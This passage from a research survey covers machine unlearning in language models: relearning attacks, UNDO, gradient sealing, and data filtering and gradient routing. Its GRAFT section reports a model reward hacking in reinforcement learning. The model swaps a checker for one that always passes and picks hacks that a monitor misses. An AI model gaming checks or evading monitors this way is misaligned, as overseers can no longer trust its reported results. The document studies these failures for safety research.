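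*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that needs no forget set, because the developer specifies only what the model should keep. The model generates text to stand in for everything else it knows, and training maximises entropy on that text while preserving performance on the chosen task. This could suit a model with one narrow job, such as answering medical questions, but it is a poor fit for removing only multiplication, because the retain set would have to cover every other ability of the model.

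## Whether the lost skill is gone or only hidden

Unlearning can bring a model's multiplication score close to zero, but the weights may still support multiplication. To test this, researchers retrain the model and compare how quickly it regains the skill with how quickly a model that never had the skill learns it. Models that lost a skill through fine-tuning alone usually regain it quickly. Training a new network on an unlearned model's outputs makes the removal far more durable, but takes a large fraction of the compute needed for full retraining. Two methods from 2026 resist some retraining and use much less compute, though their developers tested them on knowledge of facts and hazardous subjects, not on arithmetic.

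### What a relearning test measures

A test score depends only on a model's outputs, and very different weights can produce the same outputs. Imagine a skill that needs two weights. Weight b builds a useful internal feature, weight a connects that feature to the answer, and the correct answer is 1:

answer = a × b

loss = (a × b − 1)²

Suppose a model's answer is a × b, where b is the strength of a feature and a is the strength of its connection to the output. The correct answer is 1, and the loss is the squared error. One model has a = 0 and b = 2, and another has a = 0 and b = 0.1. Both answer 0 and have a loss of 1, so testing their answers can't distinguish them. A gradient step of size 0.1 raises a to 0.4 in the first model, which brings its answer to 0.8 and its loss down to 0.04. The same step raises a to only 0.02 in the second model, and its loss is still 0.996. The first model recovers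 faster because it had lost only the connection and still had a strong feature to reconnect.

Real networks can also keep a skill they no longer show, as when a few neurons hid the old skill in the small counting models. To test for this, researchers retrain the unlearned model and an oracle model, which never learned the skill, and plot their scores against the number of retraining steps. The skill was gone if the two curves coincide, but only suppressed if the unlearned model scores much higher after the same number of steps.

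The oracle model is essential because retraining can teach a missing skill as well as recover a hidden one. In the arithmetic experiment by Lee and colleagues, the oracle model had never been trained on multiplication or division, yet it reached about 50% accuracy when retrained.

Lee and colleagues retrained each model for 500 steps at each of ten step sizes. Each arithmetic run used about 2 million tokens, or 2% of what the model had seen in pretraining. Each Korean run used 8 million tokens, or 0.4%.

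With facts, researchers can instead retrain a model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on the rest, as in the experiment with fictional people. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this test and cites earlier work in which leading unlearning methods showed recovery rates above 88%. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues) reports an even clearer case in image recognition. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose from about 50% to nearly 100% after further training on only the retained images, so the network must have kept information about the forgotten ones.

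### Two students with the same answers

A skill might return quickly simply because the unlearning method aimed at the wrong behaviour, such as the even spread of probability in maximum entropy training. Lee and colleagues ruled this out by giving the original model an ideal target, the predictions of the oracle model itself:

loss = KL(oracle's prediction, student's prediction)

They trained two students this way, both with the same design as the oracle. One started from the weights of the original model, which could do all four operations, and the other started from random weights. Training covered ordinary English and all four kinds of arithmetic problem, and lasted up to 1,000 steps, as long as the original pretraining. By the end, both students had a loss close to zero, so their predictions nearly matched the oracle's.

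Lee and colleagues then retrained all three models on multiplication and division. The student with the old weights regained both skills quickly, while the student that had started from random weights learned them slowly, at about the same pace as the oracle. The result was the same for Korean and at every step size. The two students had the same teacher and training text, so the difference must come from their starting weights.

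This is strong evidence that training a model's outputs is not enough to remove a skill, however good the target. The two-weight example suggests why. If training pushes the answer towards 0, it stops as soon as a reaches 0, because the loss and the gradient are then both zero. Nothing reduces b, so the useful feature remains. The experiment used small models and products no larger than 20 × 20, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings.

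### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer who already had an oracle model would simply use it. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the oracle with an ordinary unlearned model, in a method they call unlearn-and-distill:

1. Apply a standard unlearning method to the trained model.
2. Train a new network, with random starting weights, to reproduce the unlearned model's predictions on the original training text.

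The training text still contains lines such as "7 × 8 = 56". Ordinary pretraining would train the student to predict 56, but distillation trains it to match the teacher. After maximum entropy unlearning, the teacher spreads its probability almost evenly across the possible tokens where the answer should be. The student therefore gets no useful signal about the product, but it still learns English and addition from the teacher's good predictions.

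Lee and colleagues tried this with gradient difference, maximum entropy and RMU. Each time, the distilled model regained the unwanted skill much more slowly than the unlearned model it was distilled from, and sometimes nearly as slowly as the oracle.

The weakest result was for RMU on arithmetic, where the unlearned model had already lost much of its ability to add and subtract. Distillation passes on the teacher's faults, including a poor trade-off between forgetting and retaining. The teacher's probabilities for other tokens can also reveal a skill that its answers no longer show. In a small side experiment, the team made a model unlearn stories involving trees and then distilled it, but the student still relearned them easily.

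The method's practical advantage is that it needs few labels. Only the unlearning step requires examples sorted into wanted and unwanted, and these came to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and Lee and colleagues point out that unlearning first would add little to the cost of distillation. However, their students were the same size as their teachers, so they have not tested the method with smaller students.

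### Damaging the weights instead of starting again

Training a new network from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damage follows this formula:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × noise

The noise consists of random values like those in a new network. The coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the strength of the noise. If α is 0.6, β is 0.1, a weight is 0.5 and its noise value is 0.3, the damaged weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.218. The model is unchanged when α is 0 and becomes a new random network when α and β are both 1.

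The damaged model then learns from the undamaged unlearned model until it reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained skills, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once. To measure the benefit, Lee and colleagues compared performance on the unwanted skill after retraining:

robustness = (UNDO − unlearning only) ÷ (oracle − unlearning only)

If retraining brings the unlearned model to 90% accuracy, the oracle to 50% and the UNDO model to 60%, the robustness is (60 − 90) ÷ (50 − 90) = 0.75.

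Raising α increased both robustness and the amount of training needed to repair the model. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 helped. For arithmetic, α had to be at least 0.55 to make a meaningful difference. At α = 0.6, the repair took about 35% of the pretraining data for the language model and 20% for the arithmetic model. The value of β mattered much less, and shrinking the weights without adding noise can also work.

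At UNDO's strongest setting, the resulting model was as robust as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. Lee and colleagues report that UNDO used 60 to 80% as much compute as retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. They measured compute in training steps, but each distillation step also has to run the teacher, so the real saving is probably smaller. The figure also leaves out the compute used to train the original model. UNDO saves compute for a developer who already has a trained model, but a developer who filtered the data before the first training run would need only that run.

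Lee and colleagues also compared UNDO with methods designed to resist retraining. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights that can change slightly without affecting the model's behaviour, and RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal representation of the unwanted material. UNDO kept most of its effect over 500 steps of retraining on Korean or arithmetic, while SAM and RepNoise lost much of theirs.

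The result was weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained model from Google with about 2 billion weights. Lee and colleagues used UNDO to reduce the model's scores on the WMDP questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Those scores recovered more slowly during retraining, but the model also scored lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| α | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
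| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Guessing would score 25%, so the researchers had to settle for α = 0.25. At that setting, UNDO offered about the same trade-off between lasting forgetting and general knowledge as the other methods. They attribute this to too little repair, since they distilled on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion that Google had used for pretraining. This is plausible because repairing the small models at α = 0.6 took at least 20% of their pretraining data. For Gemma-2-2B, 20% would be 400 billion tokens, over 1,000 times as many as they used. Even so, the 60 to 80% figure comes only from models with 100 and 300 million weights.

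### The argument that lasting removal cannot be cheap

Bruce Lee, the first author, draws a broader conclusion from these experiments: a method that removes a skill both cheaply and permanently may not exist. The argument can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's outputs do not determine its weights, so training the outputs can leave the structure behind a skill intact.
2. While that structure remains, retraining only has to reconnect it, which is quick.
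3. Skills do not have separate compartments. Training builds whatever weights help to predict text, and the same weights support many skills.
4. Removing a skill therefore means rebuilding shared structure, and the cost grows with how much has to change.
5. Removal that withstands determined retraining will therefore cost far more than a brief fine-tuning run.

Oracle matching supports the first two premises well, at least for small models. The third is partly true, because arithmetic operations share many but not all of their important neurons, and there is less to rebuild when two skills overlap less.

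The fourth premise has the least support. UNDO damages every weight, including those unrelated to multiplication, so it shows only how much compute a method needs when its damage is indiscriminate. Lee concedes that no formal argument shows unlearned models must keep the old structure, and makes an exception for future models whose skills are sparse and fully interpretable. Lee also regards damage as necessary but not sufficient, since a damaged model might still keep enough of the structure to recover the skill.

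Critics object that UNDO uses too much compute, because even half of the oracle's robustness takes about 30% of the compute for full retraining. They suggest that 1% might be enough if researchers aimed the noise at the weights that matter most for the unwanted skill. UNDO's developers agree that targeted noise is promising and warn against treating their percentages as fixed. They had expected distillation to need less compute, and suspect that they pretrained their models too briefly or chose poor distillation settings. This exchange weakens the argument considerably, because the targeted version, which is still only a proposal, would refute its conclusion if it worked at 1%.

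A different objection is that unlearn-and-distill is a form of data filtering. An unlearned model that produces noise on unwanted text and behaves normally elsewhere acts as a classifier. A developer could instead train a classifier on the same few labels and use it to filter out the unwanted text. The method's proponents reply that a developer can test an unlearned model before distilling it, but can see a filter's effect only after training. The critics have the stronger argument about labels, since a classifier also needs only a small labelled sample. The 0.01% figure is an advantage only over sorting all the data directly.

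Another reply in the paper is that filtering the text used for distillation may not be enough if the teacher still has the skill. Suppose a filter removes every multiplication problem but misses the sentence "The shop ordered 7 boxes of 8 pens, and 56 pens arrived." A teacher that can multiply will give "56" a high probability, and the student will learn from that probability. In a preliminary test with children's stories, student models picked up the unwanted ability from filtered text. Filtering worked for English and Korean, which rarely appear in similar contexts. Multiplication and addition problems look alike, so arithmetic is probably more like the stories than the two languages.

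A capable model might also work out a missing skill by reasoning, for example by using repeated addition to multiply. The paper accepts this but predicts that the longer route will be harder for the model and easier to notice in its written reasoning. It also points out that details such as a particular building's security arrangements are difficult to deduce. This reply is more convincing for such details than for arithmetic, because getting from addition to multiplication takes few steps.

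### Changing the less prominent directions

The impossibility argument predicts that cheap methods will fail under retraining. Xiao and colleagues looked for the reason such methods fail and tried to fix it without training a new network. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and used principal component analysis to sort the directions in which the activations vary. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and a long tail of minor components accounts for the rest. For each one, they measured how much of the change from unlearning was undone by retraining:

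recovery ratio = (value after unlearning − value after retraining) ÷ (value after unlearning − original value)

If a value falls from 10 to 2 during unlearning and returns to 9 during retraining, the ratio is (2 − 9) ÷ (2 − 10) = 0.875, so retraining reversed 87.5% of the change. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Retraining reversed much less of the change to minor components.

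A simplified mathematical model of training predicts this pattern:

recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−c × variance × number of steps)

Here c is a constant. If c × variance is 0.1 for a dominant component, 50 steps undo 99% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of that variance, 50 steps undo only 5%, and undoing 99% would take 5,000 steps. The formula assumes that training changes the network only slightly.

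Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the average activation and the largest components from the activations before computing the forget loss, so that unlearning acts on what is left. Xiao and colleagues combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which trains the MLP outputs on forget text to stop pointing in their original direction. They also combined it with CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), an earlier method that removes dominant directions from the gradient. One of their data sets, Years, contains questions about when 20th-century events took place. The original model answered 68.4% of these correctly and scored 65.1% on MMLU.

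| Method | Years, after unlearning | Years, after retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 30.8% | 54.9% | 52.0% |
| RMU + CIR | 30.7% | 37.4% | 57.1% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 33.7% | 57.2% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0% | 51.5% | 60.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 29.0% | 49.5% | 61.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 32.7% | 39.4% | 64.6% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 30.9% | 63.8% |

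The best combination kept nearly all of the model's general knowledge and regained only 5 percentage points. Most of the effect came from CIR, which alone lowered the score after retraining by 27 points with RMU and 12 points with MLP Breaking. MCU alone lowered it by 9 and 2 points.

After retraining, MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU scored 31.6% on the WMDP cybersecurity questions and 26.4% on the biology questions, compared with 57.6% and 64.0% for the original model. Without MCU, the scores were 37.2% and 29.7%. Xiao and colleagues emphasise that MCU cut the rise in the cybersecurity score during retraining from 17.0 points to 5.7. But about half of that reduction comes from a higher score before retraining (25.9% instead of 20.2%), and 20.2% is already below what guessing would give.

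These results count against a strong version of the impossibility argument, in which retraining must quickly undo any method that uses little compute. They do not show that the skill is gone, because the main comparisons include no oracle model and measure accuracy after a fixed amount of retraining instead of how much retraining it takes to restore the skill.

They may also not carry over to skills. In Xiao and colleagues' explanation, dominant components hold what many texts have in common, while minor components hold what is specific to each text, so retraining on some dates cannot restore the information specific to others. But multiplication is what thousands of problems have in common, so by the same reasoning it should lie largely in the dominant components, which recover fastest.

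### Sealing the gradients

The other 2026 method tries to slow down retraining itself. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* uses the fact that a neuron's weights change only if a gradient reaches them. In the Llama and Qwen models it studies, part of each MLP applies the SiLU function to its input u, and the gradient for the weights that produce u is proportional to the function's slope at u. The slope is 0.93 at u = 1 but about −0.0004 at u = −10, so pushing u far below zero should almost stop those weights from learning.

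The method, called GSU (Gradient-Sealed Unlearning), has three stages:

1. Briefly train a disposable copy of the model on examples of the unwanted material, and record which inputs u rise.
2. Select the units with the largest rises and discard the copy.
3. Return to the original weights and train the model to keep those inputs below a negative threshold τ, while also suppressing unwanted answers and preserving normal ones.

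The sealing loss is the average of (u − τ)² over the selected units, counting only cases where u is above τ.

One set of tests used questions about fictional authors, 20 of whom the models had never encountered, so the undefended model served much the same purpose as an oracle. The table shows extraction strength, roughly the share of an answer the model can complete word for word, after five passes of training on those authors. The defence had used either the test questions themselves or different questions about the same authors.

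| Model | Undefended | GSU, different questions | GSU, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.3% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.4% | 19.9% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.4% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9% | 92.9% | 45.1% |

GSU was usually among the best methods tested, but its protection depended heavily on knowing the retraining questions in advance. When retraining used different questions, GSU gave a modest benefit on three of the five models and none on the other two, including the largest. On the WMDP questions, the GSU model scored 34.1% on biology and 30.2% on cybersecurity after retraining, while the undefended model scored 65.4% and 43.8%. RMU scored almost as low on biology, at 34.8%, so most of the benefit there did not require sealing.

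The seal was also far from complete. In Qwen3.5-2B, the average slope at the selected units fell by only about 24% on the unwanted material and by 11% on text the model was meant to keep. After ten passes of training on the fictional authors, the GSU model's extraction strength was 5.4%, compared with 5.5% for the closest alternative. GSU had started lower and its lead had shrunk, and the study does not present this as proof of slower learning. The defended models could still learn economics, a harmless subject, about as well as undefended ones.

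A preliminary experiment in the same study may explain the limited protection. The researchers identified the 10% of MLP units in each layer that had responded most to the unwanted material, and completely blocked learning through them. The model still made about three-quarters of its usual progress. Blocking randomly chosen units had less effect, so the identified units do matter, but most of the learning could take place elsewhere in the network. This fits Lee's argument that knowledge is not stored in a separate part of the network.

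## Keeping a skill out, or separate, from the start

Removing a skill from a finished model is hard because many of the weights that support it also support other skills. A developer can avoid this problem by deciding before pretraining which skills the model should lack. Data filtering leaves out the text that teaches the unwanted skill. Gradient routing keeps that text but lets it change only a small, reserved set of weights, which the developer deletes after training. Both withstand retraining better than RMU, and both have worked well for subjects such as medicine and biology. Arithmetic would be harder to keep out, because it appears in many kinds of text and a model might work it out from the remaining text.

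### Leaving out whole documents

Lee and colleagues could filter their oracle model's training data perfectly because they knew which lines of their synthetic data contained multiplication or division. A developer working with web text has to search hundreds of millions of documents.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) filtered hazardous biology out of the training data. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. Their strong filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the higher-quality data used in a final stage. Their weak filter differed only in the final stage, where a small classifier checked the flagged documents and kept about half of them. Filtering took less than 1% as much compute as training.

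The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models scored close to chance on the WMDP biology questions when the question didn't list the possible answers and the test compared their probabilities instead. Filtering had a smaller effect when the question listed the answers. Scores on general tests hardly changed. In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's shorter article about the project, the team says it was surprised that removing about 10% of the data did so little harm, and it suspects that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

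After retraining on 300 million tokens of papers on the same subject, the filtered models scored higher, but still below the unfiltered model. This is a demanding test by the standards of unlearning research, although the retraining used only about 0.05% as much text as pretraining. The team also tried circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that scrambles a model's activations on an unwanted subject. Its effect soon wore off during retraining, even when the text had nothing to do with biology.

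An experiment at Anthropic had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

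(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

No other score fell significantly. Stricter filters mainly lowered scores in harmless chemistry and biology. It was hard to predict which filter would work best. The classifier that did best on synthetic test documents needed too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so the team used it to double-check documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. This combination slightly raised the model's score on hazardous knowledge instead of lowering it. The experiment did not include retraining.

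The two projects' different choices may explain part of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed more than they needed to, while the Anthropic team reported a threshold at which other performance did not drop. The Anthropic model also started only 8.7 points above chance, so its score had less room to fall.

### Leaving out single tokens

A document about farming may contain one sentence about a disease. Document filtering must either keep that sentence or discard the whole document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They aimed to remove medical skill while keeping skill in biology, a closely related subject. They chose medicine because small models can learn enough of it to test. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology as medicine, but not psychology or public health.

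Their data show why documents are a coarse unit. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. A document classifier flagged 18% of the documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those were medical.

To find the medical tokens, they needed labels for a classifier to learn from:

1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many separate features, and picked out 600 features related to medicine in Google's Gemma 2 9B.
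2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded far more strongly than usual. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".
3. They trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens and ran it over the whole corpus. It reads the text on both sides of a token, which helps it to tell a medical virus from a computer virus.

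They then tried two ways of filtering. Masking leaves the flagged tokens in the text but drops them from the loss:

loss = sum of −log p(token | text so far), over unflagged tokens only

Replacement also swaps each flagged token for a placeholder. Suppose a filter for multiplication flags "56" in "The shop ordered 7 boxes of 8 pens, and 56 pens arrived." With masking, the model never has to predict 56 but can still use it to predict the words that follow. Replacement removes 56 from the input, so the model can't use it for that either.

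Rathi and Radford filtered between 3 and 50% of tokens for models with 521 million weights. Whenever token filtering and document filtering reduced performance on medicine equally, token filtering reduced performance on biology less. They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest models with token filtering scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores on other subjects held up, apart from a slight drop in biology. A judge model rated their answers to ordinary health questions at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. When asked how adults get botulism, a kind of food poisoning, one of them listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

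### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The main result is a compute slowdown of more than 7,000 for the largest model with token replacement, compared with about 30 for document filtering. The slowdown is a ratio:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss

A slowdown of 7,000 means that the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering.

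The exact size of the 7,000-fold slowdown is uncertain because it seems to depend on extending the trend line beyond the models in the series. Compute grows roughly with the square of model size in a series like this one, so the largest model used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. The figure of 30 lies well within the measured range, and the gap between the two methods is too large for this uncertainty to reverse their order.

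The slowdown also depends on the subject and the measure. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) used the inverse of a similar ratio for a small model trained on children's stories. Filtering out three story topics left the model with a ratio of 0.65 on one of them, a slowdown of only about 1.5 times. Predicting a story about a missed deadline mostly takes ordinary English, which the model also learns from the other stories.

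Rathi and Radford retrained the 1.8-billion-weight models until they matched the unfiltered model's medical loss. This took 13 times as many tokens after token replacement as after RMU, 3 times as many after masking, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering. A slowdown of 7,000 does not mean that retraining takes 7,000 times as long.

All of these amounts may be small in absolute terms. Glarou and Jaggi repeated the medical experiment with their own models and counted the tokens of medical papers needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers. The table gives the results for models with about 1 billion weights.

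| Method | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Suppression consisted of one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. Relearning then took about 20 times as much training as it did after filtering alone, compared with three times as much in the smallest model. Yet 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the pretraining text.

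These numbers show a weakness in defining removal by how much training it takes to restore a skill relative to teaching it for the first time. A perfectly filtered model never had the skill, so its ratio is one by definition. But if a model that already reads English and knows some biology needs little training to learn the skill, a ratio of one offers little protection. The loss may overstate how easily the model learns the skill, because a model can also predict medical papers better by picking up their style.

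### Labels, timing and refusals

Filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but this makes the model somewhat worse at everything. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through pretraining rather than at the start.

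Filtering medical content out of a model's training data can make the model better at learning to refuse medical questions, depending on the method. Earlier research, by contrast, found that models that had seen less toxic language were worse at identifying it. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models to refuse health questions and answer general ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model with token replacement refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the general ones. The model with masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model with document filtering learned the distinction poorly and refused general questions almost as often as health questions.

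Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model only has to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Toxic language is different because it uses familiar words in a harmful way. If their explanation is right, a filtered model should struggle to distinguish one missing subject from another. Token filtering did make small models worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would find it harder to teach it to refuse only some.

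### Confining a skill to weights that the developer can delete

The model learns from any document that a filter misses, just as it does from other text. Gradient routing is meant to handle missed documents better. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the method and tested it on a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories. It worked especially well when only some of the unwanted stories had labels, but the model lost some of the skill it was meant to keep, and filtering still did the most to prevent retraining from restoring the unwanted skill.

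Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed an improved version called SGTM (Selective Gradient Masking). In their main experiment, they trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. The method works as follows:

1. Reserve a small part of every layer for biology, here one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons.
2. Sort the training text into biology, other subjects and unlabelled text.
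3. Train on each group by its own rule, as the table shows.
4. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

| Training text | Reserved weights while the model reads | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | on | reserved weights only |
| Other subjects | off | all other weights |
| Unlabelled | on | all weights |

For biology text, SGTM computes the gradient as usual, then sets it to zero for every weight not reserved for biology. The original method blocked gradients at the activations, which also distorted the gradients for other weights and let some unwanted information through.

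The earlier two-weight example shows why the rule for other subjects is necessary. Both weights start at 1, and the gradient of the multiplication loss is (−8, −4). If w₁ is reserved for multiplication, masking changes the gradient to (−8, 0), so w₂ doesn't change. But subtraction relies on both weights, and deleting w₁ at this point would raise the subtraction loss from 0 to 1. Training subtraction with w₁ switched off moves w₂ to 2, and multiplication can then reach a loss of 0 with w₁ = 1.5. Deleting w₁ now raises the multiplication loss to 9 and leaves the subtraction loss at 0.

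Unlabelled text follows no special rule, yet its effect still tends to end up in the right place. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in a subject, they respond strongly to it and receive most of the update from further text about it. Researchers call this absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured it with a model that learned English and Spanish stories and was meant to lose Spanish. They hid the labels of some Spanish text and calculated how much of it leaked into the other weights:

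leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens

With 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, a fifth of the total, the model knew as much Spanish after deletion as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. A filter that misses the same text has a leakage of 100%. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but these are tiny models.

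Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two ways of filtering Wikipedia, a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general knowledge, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model, but SGTM needed 5 to 6% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general knowledge.

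They then retrained the models until their loss on biology matched that of a model trained on everything.

| Method | Retraining steps |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Weak filter | 325 |
| Strict filter | 350 |
| SGTM | 350 |

Relearning biology took seven times as many steps after SGTM as after RMU, but no more than after strict filtering, so SGTM's advantage over filtering is in what the model retains, not in how well the removal resists relearning. The 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology, about two-thirds as many as the original training data contained. Judged by the training needed to relearn the skill, SGTM comes much closer to removal than most unlearning methods do.

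Roland and colleagues scaled the idea up to 5 billion weights with a method called GRAM. They added a separate module to the network for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on a subject always trained that subject's module but only sometimes changed the shared weights. When every document had a label, switching off a module had about the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, at every model size they tried. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the filtered subject also widened as the models grew.

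Filtering lost its lead over GRAM when half of the labels were missing. Roland and colleagues found that an ordinary model would need 85% of the full training run to match the filtered model on the unwanted subjects, and 60% to match the GRAM model. GRAM was clearly better, but its model still had considerable knowledge of those subjects.

### Routing unwanted behaviour during reinforcement learning

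Developers can also use gradient routing in later stages of training. In reinforcement learning, a model may discover reward hacks, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly. A developer can penalize the hacks that an automatic monitor detects, but the model may then learn hacks that the monitor misses.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposed GRAFT, which does not change the reward. GRAFT freezes the pretrained weights and trains two sets of added neurons, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter. When the monitor flags an answer, training updates only the forget adapter, at double strength. Other answers update both. In between, the model trains on a related task that offers no opportunity to cheat, with only the retain adapter switched on. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

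GRAFT was tested on Qwen3-8B with a version of Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle, in which the model submits both a solution and the program that checks it. The model could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor could detect only the first.

With a penalty for flagged answers, the model stopped replacing the check but removed the rule in about 26% of its attempts. A developer relying on the monitor would have seen no cheating. With GRAFT, the model replaced the check in up to 38% of its attempts during training, but it hardly cheated at all once one adapter was deleted. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, it then solved 16 percentage points more than before training. Without routing, deleting one adapter left cheating at about 22%.

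The likely reason is that GRAFT let the model keep using the hack it had found, so training put little pressure on it to find others. Ward and colleagues found only weak evidence of absorption. In small exploratory experiments, they did not see the clear separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

GRAFT can fail if a model starts to cheat every time, because there are then no honest solutions for it to learn from. Useful learning can also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when the adapter is removed. In the team's supervised experiment with Qwen3-32B, the GRAFT model never cheated on programming tasks when the prompt told it to, while a model trained only on honest solutions cheated about 30% of the time. This shows that GRAFT removes a tendency to cheat, but nothing in the result suggests that the model lost the programming skill needed to do so. The experiment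 used only 99 tasks and one training run per method.

### Skills that are hard to keep out

Medicine suits filtering because most of what a model needs to know about it appears in recognisably medical text. Arithmetic is harder to filter out because models seem to learn it from procedures that appear in many kinds of text. Even if a filter removed every example of multiplication, a capable model could still multiply by repeated addition.

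Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier looks for tokens about medicine, although they want to remove every token that makes the model better at medicine, and some of those may not look medical. They recall that GPT-2 learned some French from short quotations in otherwise English documents. They also warn that much larger models might learn a skill from the few examples that filtering misses, which would reverse the favourable trend with size. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the emergence of unsafe abilities from permitted data as an open question.

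A user can also supply the filtered-out information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues asked their filtered models questions about scientific abstracts, the models scored near chance without the abstracts but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included them. This relies on reading comprehension, which no developer would want to filter out. A prompt that explains long multiplication might restore that skill in the same way, if the model can still add and follow instructions.

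A different problem arises when a wanted skill depends on the unwanted one, as long division depends on multiplication. If text about long division trains only the reserved weights, the model loses division when the developer deletes them, but if it trains the shared weights, they learn multiplication too. A developer who filters the training data faces the same choice for every worked example. *Open Technical Problems* discusses the corresponding case in computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to separate skills that overlap this much.

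*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested how the overlap between biology and other knowledge affects unlearning. It applied SGTM during only a fraction of the training steps, which produced models that separated biology from other knowledge to different degrees. Unlearning biology did more damage to other knowledge when the two were more entangled. Because only the training procedure varied, this is good evidence that entanglement causes some of the damage and that a developer can reduce it during pretraining.

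Finally, the developer has to choose which skills to keep out before pretraining. A developer who later wants to keep out another skill, or who finds a fault in the filter, must repeat the pretraining or fall back on unlearning or UNDO. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments with pretraining data as powerful but expensive, prone to error and slow to give feedback. Adding a skill back is easier, since the developer can train the filtered model on the missing text.

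Gradient routing lets the developer leave more of the decision about which skills to include until after training. A single training run with SGTM produces one model with the skill and, after deletion, one without it. With GRAM's four modules, the developer can switch each subject on or off separately, which gives 16 combinations. Filtering would need a separate training run for each combination. But the developer still has to choose the four subjects and label text about them before training starts.

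### Why filtering fine-tuning data may do little

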